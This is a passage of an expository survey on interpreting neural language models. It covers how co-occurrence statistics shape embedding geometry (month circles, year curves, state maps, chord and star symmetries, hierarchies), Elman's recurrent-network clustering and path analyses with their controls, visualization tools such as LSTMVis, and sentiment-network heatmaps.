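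Measurements of real models show that their vocabulary vectors become organised early in training. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, from Pythia's output vectors alone. These vectors turn the final hidden state into a score for each possible next token. In the 160-million-parameter version, the probes' median accuracy rose from chance (50%) to 87% by the end of training. All 35 categories were detectable by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through. Information such as word frequency and length could not account for this. Final accuracy was still 84% when variants like "dog" and "Dog" were not split between the probes' training and test data.

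Papadimitriou and Prince (2026), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, tracked input and output vectors during training and compared their geometry with meaning, grammar and word frequency. He and colleagues describe their results as consistent with that early organisation. Both findings fit a theory in which strong statistical patterns are learned first, but early learning alone doesn't establish that the vectors follow the eigenvectors of a co-occurrence table. The timing also depends on training settings as well as the text. In small models trained from scratch, He and colleagues made the output vectors develop sooner by raising those vectors' learning rate.

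In practice, trained networks seldom form exact parallelograms. To find out why, Yang and colleagues solved a two-layer linear network that learns two binary concepts from examples with known targets. Let $\nu$ be the strength of the product of the two concepts divided by the strength of the concept of interest, with $\nu_x$ measured in the inputs and $\nu_y$ in the targets. At the end of training, the cosine between the two differences is

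$$\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

If the ratios are 0.25 and 0.04, the cosine is 0.82. It reaches 1 only if the inputs or the targets contain no product term. Adding layers to the linear network makes the differences more parallel. But Yang and colleagues also prove that two common nonlinear functions make them less parallel, and they report evidence of this effect in Gemma 4, an openly released language model. Their theory assumes simple symmetric data and an output layer that is always perfectly adjusted, so the formula is a guide to what weakens analogies but does not predict the cosine in Gemma.

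In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) give the most direct link between word counts and large models. They apply the same eigenvector formula to attributes that vary continuously, such as the time of year, and use it to predict curves instead of parallelograms. The predicted shapes closely match both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of a large language model.

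## Why months form circles and places form maps

When the vectors for the twelve months are plotted on their two strongest principal components, they fall on a circle in calendar order. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues reported such circles for months in Llama and for weekdays in Mistral, two openly released language models. In their 2026 paper on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues found the circle of months in word vectors computed from counts of how often pairs of words occur near each other in Wikipedia. In those vectors and in the language model Gemma 2 2B, the years from 1700 to 2020 form a long rippled curve, and the US states spread over a bent sheet that roughly preserves the map. Because the Wikipedia vectors come only from those counts, these shapes don't require a transformer or any processing of whole sentences.

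### From equal gaps to a circle

The explanation starts from translation symmetry. For months, this means that how strongly two of them co-occur depends only on the gap between them. January and February, for example, co-occur about as often as November and December. Let $C(d)$ be the entry for two months $d$ apart in $M^\star$, the normalised co-occurrence table whose eigenvectors give the word vectors. The row for February is then the row for January moved one place along, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Such a table is circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves.

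To see this, multiply the table by a cosine wave with $k$ cycles per year. For month $m$, the result is

$$\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k(m+d)}{12}=\Big[\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12}\Big]\cos\frac{2\pi km}{12}$$

where $d$ runs over all twelve gaps. The sine terms cancel because a gap of three months forwards has the same $C$ as one of three months backwards. The multiplication returns the original wave times the number in brackets, which is therefore its eigenvalue, $\lambda_k$. The sine wave with the same number of cycles has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs and give month $m$ the coordinates

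$$w_m=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{12}}\Big(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\ \dots\Big)$$

In the first two coordinates, consecutive months lie 30° apart on a circle, so one trip around takes a year. In the next two, they lie 60° apart, so one trip takes six months, and January and July share a point.

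The numbers $\lambda_k$ are the Fourier coefficients of $C$, and they set the size of each circle. Here is an invented example:

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |

Each gap from one to five months occurs in both directions, so

$$\lambda_1=1+2(0.7\cdot0.87+0.4\cdot0.5+0.2\cdot0-0.1\cdot0.5-0.05\cdot0.87)=2.43$$

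The same sum gives 0.85 for $\lambda_2$ and 0.40 for $\lambda_3$. The yearly circle has a radius of 0.64, the half-yearly one 0.38 and the four-monthly one 0.26. A two-dimensional PCA plot shows only the yearly circle. A third axis adds one of the half-yearly waves, which bends the circle into a saddle shape.

The yearly circle is the largest because $C$ falls smoothly as the gap grows. If every month co-occurred equally often with every other month, all the $\lambda_k$ above would be equal and no circle would stand out. On Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the fall is roughly exponential. If the year has length 2 and the association falls by a factor of $e$ over a distance $\sigma$, the circle with $k$ turns per year has a radius proportional to

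$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2\pi^2k^2}}$$

when there are many evenly spaced words. Whatever the value of $\sigma$, this keeps the half-yearly circle between half the size of the yearly one and the same size.

### Measuring the months in 17 million words

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, tested these predictions on text8, a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia in which every month except "may" occurs about 3,000 times. "May" occurs 19,115 times, mostly as the verb. They kept an occurrence of "may" only if it was right after a digit, right before two digits, or next to another month. That left 3,129 occurrences, similar to the other months.

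Averaging the table over all pairs with the same gap explained 87% of the variation among individual pairs, so the symmetry is approximate but strong. The resulting vectors were close to the theory:

| | Theory | text8 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between months, yearly circle | 30° | 31° (median) |
| Angle between months, half-yearly circle | 60° | 66° (median) |
| Two eigenvalues of the yearly circle | equal | 2.17 and 1.59 |
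| Two eigenvalues of the half-yearly circle | equal | 0.88 and 0.76 |

Because the eigenvalues are unequal, the yearly circle is an oval, about 17% longer in one direction than the other. The half-yearly circle is about two thirds the size of the yearly one, within the range that exponential decay allows.

Storan and colleagues then rotated the predicted circles to fit the measured ones and compared them month by month, which gave an average cosine of 0.96. Shuffling the month labels lowered it to 0.35, which is above zero because the rotation can partly fit even a wrong order. Without the special treatment of "may", the score was 0.90. The theory's values of $C$ came from the same text, so these scores show how nearly symmetric text8 is and don't test predictions about new text.

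A language model can use context to tell that "May" means the month. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the word alone, the word's vector was out of place among the other months in every layer. When the prompt was "The month of the year is May", this distortion faded over successive layers.

### Years and maps

Years don't wrap round, since 2020 isn't next to 1700. The earliest and latest years have neighbours on only one side, so the table is no longer circulant. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for exponential decay and found that the coordinates are still waves but no longer have to complete a whole number of cycles.

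Suppose the association falls by a factor of $e$ over half the period. By the formula, the strongest coordinate then completes about 0.65 of a cycle over the period, and the next completes about 1.05. The strongest rises over most of the period, while the next starts low, peaks in the middle and falls again. Plotting the second against the first gives an arch, open at the bottom. The weaker coordinates oscillate faster and by smaller amounts, and appear as ripples when a plot includes a third dimension.

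The measured curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss those years that the symmetry breaks locally. Gemma shows another departure because it splits a year into single digits, which gives 1735, 1835 and 1935 similar vectors although they are at least a century apart.

Places need two coordinates instead of one. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that association depends only on the distance between the states' centres. They computed the eigenvectors numerically because the states don't form a regular grid. The strongest eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, and similar patterns appear in the Wikipedia vectors, in a text-embedding model and in Gemma. This evidence is less rigorous than that for months, because they chose the constants in their formula by eye and judged the match by comparing coloured maps. For Gemma, they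 also left out the strongest component, which mainly separated states whose names have two tokens, such as New York, from the rest.

Although these curves and sheets bend, a linear formula can often recover the year or the latitude from the vectors. The formula adds up waves to approximate a straight line. Over a range one cycle long, the best single sine wave leaves 39% of the squared error, the first five leave 11% and the first ten leave 6%. Maps need more components because, with $r$ components, the upper bound on the error shrinks as $1/r$ on a line but only as $1/\sqrt r$ on a sheet.

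### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

To test whether the circle comes from phrases such as "from March to April", Karkada and colleagues changed the table so that every pair of months co-occurred exactly as often as chance predicts, which set all 144 cells for pairs of months to zero. Their summary describes this as removing every sentence in which two months appear together, but that would also have removed some of the months' co-occurrences with other words, which the edited table keeps.

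The months still formed a circle in the right order with 1,000-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The dot products among the months were even close to the original co-occurrence values, although the cells containing those values had been deleted.

The vectors could fit the zeros in the table if they had as many dimensions as there are words. They have only 1,000, so they can't fit each cell and instead follow the table's broad patterns. The season is one of these patterns because it affects many words besides the months. For example, "ski" tends to appear with "December" and "beach" with "August".

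Karkada and colleagues give each seasonal word $i$ a peak time $t_i$. At time $t$ in a year of length $T$, the word is $1+g(t-t_i)$ times as common as on average, and once the time is fixed, words occur independently of one another. If $g$ is a cosine wave of height 0.8, averaging over the year gives

$$\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}=1+0.32\cos\frac{2\pi(t_i-t_j)}{T}$$

Two words with the same peak then co-occur 1.32 times as often as chance, and two words whose peaks are half a year apart co-occur 0.68 times as often. The formula depends only on the gap between the peaks, so translation symmetry follows from the shared calendar and no longer has to be assumed. As with king and queen, deleting the words' own cells barely changes the pattern, because many other words share it.

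They also tested this explanation on very small tables. A table of the twelve months and ten seasonal words, with the months' own cells still at zero, was enough to recover the circle. A table that replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not recover the order of the months. The choice of seasonal words was not entirely independent, since it relied on their similarity to the month vectors. But adding more random words from the vocabulary also reduced the error, though more slowly.

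In a real vocabulary, some words differ by season and others by attributes such as gender. Karkada and colleagues show that, in a model that combines the two, the waves and the two-valued attributes occupy perpendicular directions as long as they affect co-occurrence independently. The same vectors can therefore contain both the circle and the parallelograms without distorting either.

### Chords and stars

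Shifting every month forward by one leaves the co-occurrence table nearly unchanged. Storan and colleagues extend the argument to any family of words that has such moves, provided the moves form a group, meaning that any two can be combined and each can be undone. They prove that the group determines the possible shapes of the vectors, while the text determines how large each shape is.

One example is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The moves are transposition, which raises every chord by the same number of semitones, and inversion, which swaps major and minor chords. Averaging the co-occurrence table over pairs of chords that these moves make equivalent kept 82.2% of its variation and left only 19 separate numbers. Transposition alone kept 83.0% with 26 numbers, so adding inversion lost only 0.8 percentage points. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came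 close to 82.2%.

The theory predicts two interleaved circles of equal size, one for major chords and one for minor. In the strongest pair of coordinates, each semitone is a step of 150°, so C and C sharp are almost opposite each other. C and G are seven semitones apart, and seven steps make 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns, so they are neighbours. This order is the circle of fifths from music theory. The average cosine between the predicted and measured vectors was 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled chords. In ChordBERT, a small transformer for chord sequences, the figures were 0.91 and 0.29.

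For stars, the moves are rotations of a sphere and the waves are spherical harmonics. The three simplest harmonics are the three coordinates of a point on the sphere, and the next group has five. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches the sky. Storan and colleagues reanalysed their data and also found the group of five, which a plain sphere would not contain. In Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters), the average cosine with the theory was 0.92 for the three simplest harmonics and 0.73 for the next five, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 when the objects were shuffled. Five of the seven models had the harmonics in the predicted order, but in GPT-OSS-120B the order was scrambled.

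Storan and colleagues also looked for the sphere in ordinary text. In four old stargazing guides totaling 131,000 words, the cosine for the simplest harmonics was 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. In text8, which is 130 times as large, co-occurrence had almost no relation to position in the sky, partly because words such as "peacock" and "mimosa" usually don't refer to stars. The researchers picked the four guides from 24 astronomy books because co-occurrence in them already correlated with sky position. The result shows that such text can produce the sphere, but not that the language models learned it from books like these.

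### Categories inside categories

Some words form a hierarchy instead of a line or a sphere. An owl is a bird, and a bird is an animal. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, measure the distance between two words by counting the links between them in WordNet, a database that connects each noun to more general ones. On average, closer words co-occur more often, and the association falls roughly exponentially with distance.

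One example is a tree of seven words, with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" below "animal". A vector that is positive for "bird", equally negative for "fish" and zero elsewhere is an eigenvector, because every other word is equally far from both and their contributions to it cancel. Its eigenvalue is $f(0)-f(2)$, where $f(d)$ is the association at distance $d$. Nava and Wyart's fitted curve, $f(d)=1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$, gives 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80. The split between flowers and trees has the same eigenvalue. The split between plants and animals has a larger one, 2.71, because the three words on each side have the same sign and their associations add. The only larger eigenvalue, 3.47, belongs to a component with the same sign for all seven words.

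Broad divisions therefore come before fine ones. Nava and Wyart checked this on many 15-word trees sampled from WordNet, using both the output vectors of Gemma 2B and vectors computed from co-occurrence counts. For both sets of vectors, the strongest directions matched the theory much better than with shuffled words. Nava and Wyart excluded words with several meanings, such as "seal".

Nava and Wyart's result also offers a simpler explanation for an earlier finding. Park and colleagues had argued that a language model should represent "bird" as the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular refinement, so that changing a bird into a fish would not affect whether it is an animal. Gemma's vectors come close to this pattern, but so do vectors built from Nava and Wyart's fitted curve alone. The nearly perpendicular vectors are therefore weak evidence that the model has a special mechanism for categories.

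### Does a language model use the circle?

The proofs above apply to word vectors that reproduce $M^\star$. The match with large language models has been measured, but nobody has derived it from how transformers learn. Even for word vectors, the formulas predict the relative sizes of the circles better than their absolute sizes. One reason is that they assume $M^\star$ has no negative eigenvalues, while the Wikipedia table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive.

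The theory also gives positions only for the words, so the line joining them in a plot may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that mentioning an early or late hour moves a weekday's vector slightly towards the day before or after, as if the circle recorded continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with prompts that combined clock times and days. The shifts appeared but never exceeded 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Pushing a day's vector halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. When they moved the vector steadily round the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. In nearly 50,000 excerpts from web text, the vectors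 clustered around the seven days, with empty gaps between them. In Llama, the weekdays look more like seven separate states arranged in a ring than points on a continuous circle.

A model can have a circle of months without being able to do calendar arithmetic, even though the circle would be convenient for it, since adding six months is half a turn. GPT-2 has circles for weekdays and months, but Engels and colleagues report that it gets only trivial accuracy on questions such as "Two days from Monday is".

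Llama-3.1-8B can do arithmetic with months, with 82% accuracy for gaps of up to a year, but it first adds them as ordinary numbers instead of moving around the circle of months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on questions such as which month is six months after August. When part of its internal state at layer 18 was copied into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. For six months after August, the eighth month, the expected sum is 14. Copying in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a question about months, made the model answer "February". At the position where the model gives its answer, the circle of months became detectable only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum. The addition involved circles for numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and not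 the twelve-month circle.

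## Following a recurrent network's hidden state from word to word

A recurrent network computes a new hidden state, which is a list of numbers, after every word. This state also depends on the earlier words, so "boy" at the start of a sentence and "boy" at the end produce different states. Elman's 1990 paper showed how to find grammatical categories in these states, and later methods mostly extend or correct his method.

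### Elman's artificial sentences

Elman wrote a program that generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate". The vocabulary had 18 nouns and 11 verbs, in overlapping categories such as humans, food and breakable objects. Templates determined which categories could follow one another. A human could eat only food, for example, but a dragon could eat food, animals or humans.

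Each word was a one-hot vector of 31 bits, two of them spare. The network had 150 hidden units and 150 context units, which held a copy of the hidden units' previous values. It read the sentences six times as one unbroken stream of about 27,500 words and had to predict the next word at each step.

The raw error after training was 0.88, compared with 1.0 for a network that outputs only zeros. Even correct probabilities would give a high error, because most next words are impossible to predict exactly. If ten words are equally likely to follow, the best output gives each of them 0.1, and its squared error is still 0.9² + 9·0.1² = 0.90. Elman therefore compared the outputs with how often each word followed the same beginning of a sentence. The average cosine between the two was 0.92, so the network had learned the probabilities well.

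### The tree of words

Elman then froze the weights, ran the stream through the network once more and saved the 150 hidden values after each word. Averaging all the states for the same word gave 29 vectors. He sorted these by hierarchical clustering, which starts with every vector in its own group, joins the two closest groups and repeats this until only one is left. The resulting tree had these main branches:

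- **Verbs**, divided by whether they always, sometimes or never take an object.
- **Animate nouns**, divided into humans and animals, with large animals such as "lion" and "dragon" apart from small ones such as "mouse".
- **Inanimate nouns**, divided into food, breakable things ("plate", "glass") and a third group of "car", "book" and "rock".

The network could only have found these categories in the word order, where Elman had put them by using templates. Nothing connected "dragon" to anything outside the text. Elman credits Jay McClelland with comparing the task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

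Elman then made up a word, "zog", and gave it a bit pattern that the network had never received. He generated 10,000 new sentences with "zog" wherever "man" could occur and ran them through the network without further training. In the new tree, "zog" took the place that "man" had occupied.

Elman compares this to a person guessing an unfamiliar word's meaning from its context. The result also shows how much of a hidden state comes from the preceding words. If "zog" used one of the spare bits, that bit was always zero during training, so training never adjusted its weights. Only the preceding words could then have caused "zog" to be grouped with the words for humans.

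### What averaging hides

In a footnote, Elman passes on a warning from Tony Plate that averaging could create such clusters even without any learning. A simplified untrained network shows how. Suppose its state is the sum of a random vector for the current word and another random vector for the previous word, where all these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular. If "boy" and "girl" each follow "see" half the time and "chase" the other half, their average states are

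$$\text{boy}+\tfrac12\,\text{after-see}+\tfrac12\,\text{after-chase},\qquad \text{girl}+\tfrac12\,\text{after-see}+\tfrac12\,\text{after-chase}$$

The two nouns' averages have a dot product of ¼ + ¼ = 0.5, and each has a squared length of 1.5, so their cosine is 0.33. A verb follows different words, so its average has a cosine of 0 with both. The tree would therefore group the two nouns together even though the network has learned nothing.

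Plate's remedy was to cluster every occurrence separately and check that each one is closest to others of the same word. Elman did this and found no occurrence in another word's branch. The tree above the level of single words also stayed the same. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because many clustering programs join groups by the average distance between their members. If $a$ and $b$ are occurrences of two words, with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, then

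$$\text{average of }\lVert a-b\rVert^2=\lVert\bar a-\bar b\rVert^2+V_a+V_b$$

where $V$ is a word's average squared distance from its own mean. The averages therefore return in the upper branches. In the toy network, this figure is 3 for "boy" and "girl" and 4 for "boy" and a verb that also follows two words equally often. If the current word counts slightly more than the previous one, every occurrence is also closest to others of the same word. The untrained toy network would pass Plate's test.

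Elman reports no comparison with an untrained network. His verb groups are better evidence of learning than the split between nouns and verbs. In his templates, verbs of perception and verbs that never take an object both follow only human nouns, so the preceding word cannot distinguish them. They differ in what comes next, which affects the hidden state only if the network has learned to predict it. *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks* clustered hidden states in many ways and got similar results, which seemed to be already implicit in the statistics of the training sequences.

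Averaging also hides differences between uses of the same word. In Elman's sentences, "break" can take an object or appear without one, but averaging gives both uses a single position. When he kept the occurrences of "boy" separate, those at the start of a sentence mostly formed one group and those at the end formed another, arranged by the words that came before them. The occurrences of "girl" were arranged in the same way. The states therefore recorded both the word and something about its place in the sentence.

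### Paths through embedded clauses

A tree shows how similar states are, but not the order in which they occur. In a second paper, Elman (1991) plotted the path the state takes as the network reads a sentence. His new grammar had eight nouns, two names, twelve verbs, "who" and a full stop. It allowed clauses inside clauses, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear".

The network, now with 70 main hidden units, failed to learn when it received the complicated sentences from the start. It learned when Elman trained it in four stages. The first stage had only simple sentences, and in the next three, 25%, 50% and 75% of the sentences had embedded clauses. On new sentences, the average cosine between the network's predictions and the true probabilities was 0.85.

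He then ran PCA on the hidden states and compared the paths of nearly identical sentences along the components. One pair was "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had appeared in training. Along the second component, the paths separated at the first noun, stayed apart through "who boys chase" and came together at the main verb. This component tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural. Researchers later traced the same property to individual units in LSTMs.

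To see how the network represented embedded clauses, Elman plotted the first principal component of its hidden state against the eleventh. A simple sentence, "boy chases boy", traced a path from subject to verb to object. A clause beginning with "who" traced a similar path, shifted left and slightly down, that lay closer to the noun the clause described. A clause inside that clause shifted the path again. After about three levels, the positions became too imprecise to distinguish the levels. This harmed predictions most when one clause interrupted another, because predicting the outer verb still depended on the outer subject.

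The choice of components calls for some caution, because seventy components give 2,415 possible two-dimensional plots, and someone who looks through enough of them will probably find an attractive one. The eleventh component can also account for at most one eleventh of the variance, or 9%. Elman says the pattern held for all sentences of the same grammatical form, which makes it less likely to be an accident of one example.

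The paths also contained more information than the task required. When one clause follows another at the end of a sentence, the network could process each clause as if it were the first, yet its states differed from clause to clause. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) reports a similar result for strings from a small artificial grammar, where clustering showed that the states encoded information about the entire path through the grammar. Elman notes that some of these distinctions made no difference to the predictions, so a difference between two states doesn't prove that the network uses it.

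### From Elman's experiments to a procedure

Elman's two papers suggest the following steps for any recurrent network:

1. Freeze the weights and run a text through the network. Save the hidden state after every word, together with the word, its position and the few words before it. For an LSTM, save the cell state too.
2. Average the states by word for an overview, but keep the individual occurrences.
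3. Cluster both versions, and check where the occurrences of a few familiar words end up.
4. Run PCA on states from a large sample of text. If PCA uses only the sentences in the plot, its axes may reflect oddities of those sentences.
5. Plot the paths of sentence pairs that differ in one respect. Choose the components using some pairs and check them on others.
6. Repeat everything with the controls described below.

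### Finding passages with the same pattern

Clustering works best when someone already knows which sentences to compare. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) introduced an interactive tool for finding such sentences in a large text. The tool plots each unit's activation as a line across the words. Earlier tools often used heatmaps, as in studies of sentiment networks, which place units next to each other in an arbitrary order.

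The user selects a span of words and a threshold, and the tool lists the units whose values stay at or above the threshold throughout the span. The user can also require them to be below it just before or just after. Here are four invented units:

| Unit | saw | the | old | dog | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
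| 4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.1 |

For "the old dog" and a threshold of 0.3, the tool selects units 1, 2 and 3. Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes unit 3, and requiring a low value at "saw" removes unit 2. Unit 4 follows the phrase just as closely as unit 1, but the tool misses it because its values are negative.

The tool then searches the text for other spans that would select similar units. It ranks each span by the size of $S_1\cap S_2$, the number of units shared between the user's selection ($S_1$) and that span ($S_2$), and breaks ties in favour of spans with fewer extra units. The top 50 appear in rows, and the user can colour them with labels such as parts of speech. If a selected noun phrase brings up 50 other noun phrases, that supports the guess that these units track noun phrases.

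Strobelt and colleagues first tried this on an artificial language of brackets nested up to four deep, with digits giving the depth. Activations changed mostly at the brackets. Selecting "(4" picked out several units that were active at the fourth level, and the search found other stretches of varying lengths at that level.

Their main example was a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer, trained to predict the next word in *Wall Street Journal* text. Selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases, many of them starting with different words. Selecting a span that began with "has invited" returned verb phrases. Strobelt and colleagues acknowledge that the tool cannot confirm a guess based on such matches, so they tested it separately. They computed the set $S_1$ for every phrase of more than one word in a labelled part of the text and ran PCA on these on-off patterns. Noun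 phrases and verb phrases formed largely separate groups.

This shows that the pattern extends beyond a few chosen phrases, but it doesn't show that the network represents phrases as such. Noun phrases often start with words like "the" and end in a noun, so units that respond to the last word or two could produce the same separation.

Single units were easier to interpret in an LSTM trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs. Some switched on at the start of a common chord progression and off when it resolved. In networks trained on text, interpretable units were rare apart from those for quotation marks, brackets and commas. A researcher working on DNA sequences used the tool to debug his network and noticed that one layer used very few of its units.

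### Displaying a state by the words it predicts

LSTMVis explains a state by finding similar passages. In *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings*, Sawatzky, Bergner and Popowich (2019) instead translated the state into words. They trained a linear classifier to predict the next word from a single internal vector alone, then drew the most likely words as small bars next to a rectangle coloured by the words' main part of speech. A pale rectangle meant that no part of speech dominated.

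They trained one classifier for each of 17 kinds of vector in a two-layer LSTM: the word vector and eight kinds of vector in each layer, including its gates and cell state. Every display uses the same vocabulary, so a reader can compare otherwise unrelated vectors. In one example, which contains the words "she emphasized", the part of the second layer's cell state carried over from earlier words still pointed to a noun after "she". Once the network added the new content, the cell state pointed to a verb.

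Sawatzky and colleagues measured the classifiers by perplexity, which is the number of equally likely words that would be as hard to choose between. The LSTM scored 66.5 and the classifier for its final hidden state scored 70, so the predictions displayed for that state are close to the network's own. The perplexity for the second layer's cell state was several orders of magnitude higher than for most other vectors. The researchers explain that the cell holds information for later words, which the rest of the network is needed to turn into a prediction.

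This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. With a vocabulary of 14,787 words, giving every word the same probability would produce a perplexity of 14,787. A classifier that does much worse must be putting high probability on the wrong words, which a lack of information alone doesn't explain. Part of the problem may therefore be how the classifier fits the cell's values, so its display of the cell state is less reliable than its display of the hidden state.

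RNNVis, which Ming and colleagues published in 2017, groups hidden units and words together using a method called co-clustering. It starts with a table that has a row for each unit, a column for each word and the unit's expected response to that word in each cell. Co-clustering rearranges the rows and columns so that strong responses form blocks. One block might link forty units to words such as "good" and "great". This gives an overview that LSTMVis lacks, but each expected response is an average over contexts, so, like Elman's averages, it hides how the response to a word varies with context.

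### Controls

An untrained network of the same size shows which patterns come from the text and the network's design alone. Its random weights should have the same typical scale as the trained network's initial weights, because larger recurrent weights make earlier words affect the hidden state more. Using several random seeds is better than using one. If the untrained network's tree separates nouns from verbs almost as clearly, the trained network's tree is weak evidence of learning.

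When two hidden states are compared at the same current word, any difference between them must come from earlier in the text. The states at the two occurrences of "boy" in "boy chases boy" can be compared this way.

Earlier in the text may still mean just one word back. A recent-word baseline measures how much of the state the last $k$ words can explain. For each sequence of $k$ words, let $\bar h_k$ be the average state after that sequence in one part of the text, and let $\bar h$ be the overall average. In another part of the text, compute

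$$R_k^2=1-\frac{\sum_t\lVert h_t-\bar h_k(w_{t-k+1},\dots,w_t)\rVert^2}{\sum_t\lVert h_t-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

The averages need to be tested on separate text because many sequences occur only once, and the average of one state is just that state. If a sequence is missing from the first part, a shorter one can be used instead. If $R_1^2$ is 0.60 and $R_3^2$ is 0.95, the last three words explain 95% of the variance in the state, and any claim about clauses has to be based on the remaining 5%. That 5% may still matter, since a small difference in the state can change which verb the network predicts next.

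Elman's pair of sentences with "who boys chase" does well on this test. Those three words are the same in both sentences, so the difference that remains after "chase" must come from the first noun. An untrained network could also keep a fading trace of that noun, but nothing would make it keep the trace along one of its strongest components, or drop it at the main verb, where the current words themselves differ. Elman's plot is therefore better evidence of learned grammar than his tree, although it shows the paths converging along only one component.

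In *State space models can express n-gram languages*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2023) trained a network on artificial English in which the last three words determine which words can come next. In a PCA plot, its hidden states formed one cluster for each three-word ending. The network had learned its task almost perfectly, but recent words fully explain these clusters. Someone who saw similar clusters in a study of ordinary English could overestimate what the network knows about grammar.

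### Transformers and newer recurrent networks

Most of these methods also work on transformers, with some changes. A transformer computes a vector for each position in every layer, and attention gives each position access to all the earlier ones. Because no single state carries the network's memory from word to word, researchers more often follow one word's vector through the layers. *Visualizing and Explaining Language Models* (Braşoveanu and Andonie, 2022) lists studies that use PCA and t-SNE in this way. It also includes exBERT, which combines views of the text, the word vectors and the attention patterns.

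Researchers also display a transformer's internal states by the words they predict, as with recurrent networks. The logit lens does this by applying the transformer's own output layer to vectors from earlier layers, so it doesn't need a separate classifier for each layer.

Research on recurrent networks has also revived, largely because they need less memory than transformers when generating text. Current designs include Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, an extended form of the LSTM. Mamba belongs to the state space models, whose simplest form updates its state without a nonlinear function:

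$$h_t=Ah_{t-1}+Bx_t=Bx_t+ABx_{t-1}+A^2Bx_{t-2}+\dots$$

Here, the weights show how far back the memory goes. If $A^3$ is zero, the state depends on only the last three words. In a model that Nandakumar and colleagues trained, all but one of the eigenvalues of $A$ were below 1 in magnitude, so along almost every direction older words fade gradually instead of disappearing after a fixed number of steps. Along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.5, only 3% of a word's contribution remains five words later. Mamba makes the update depend on the current word, so a single matrix no longer describes its memory, and researchers again have to run sentences through the model and record the states to find out what it retains.

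## Seeing how a sentiment network combines words and which words count

A sentiment network turns a sentence into a single judgement, such as "very negative". Its hidden states can show how it combines words, as in "not good", but finding which words the judgement depends on requires other methods. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) used both approaches in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, on small networks trained on film reviews, and one of their examples exposed a flaw in the most common way of scoring how much each word matters.

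### Three networks trained on film reviews

The reviews came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 11,855 sentences. It also gives a sentiment label to every phrase within them, for a total of 215,154 labelled phrases. The labels have five levels, from very negative to very positive. Li and colleagues trained three networks, all with 60-dimensional word vectors and hidden states:

| Network | Accuracy, five levels | Accuracy, positive or negative |
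|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 42.9% | 85.0% |
| LSTM | 46.9% | 87.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 48.8% | 87.8% |

The differences are small. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) ran the released version of the bidirectional network in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, and it scored 46.3% and 82.9%. These scores fall short of the network's published scores by more than the ordinary LSTM's published scores do.

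### Heatmaps of "a lot" and "not"

The hidden state after the last word of a phrase is a list of 60 numbers. Li and colleagues drew each list as a row of coloured bars and compared the rows for similar phrases. Adding "a lot", "so much" or "incredibly" strengthened the values in a few dimensions. Negation reversed the values in some others, though less clearly.

Some of these patterns could be accidental, because there are 60 dimensions and only a few phrases. If signs changed at random, about four of the 60 dimensions would flip in every one of four phrase pairs. As with Elman's PCA components, the chosen dimensions need checking on other phrases.

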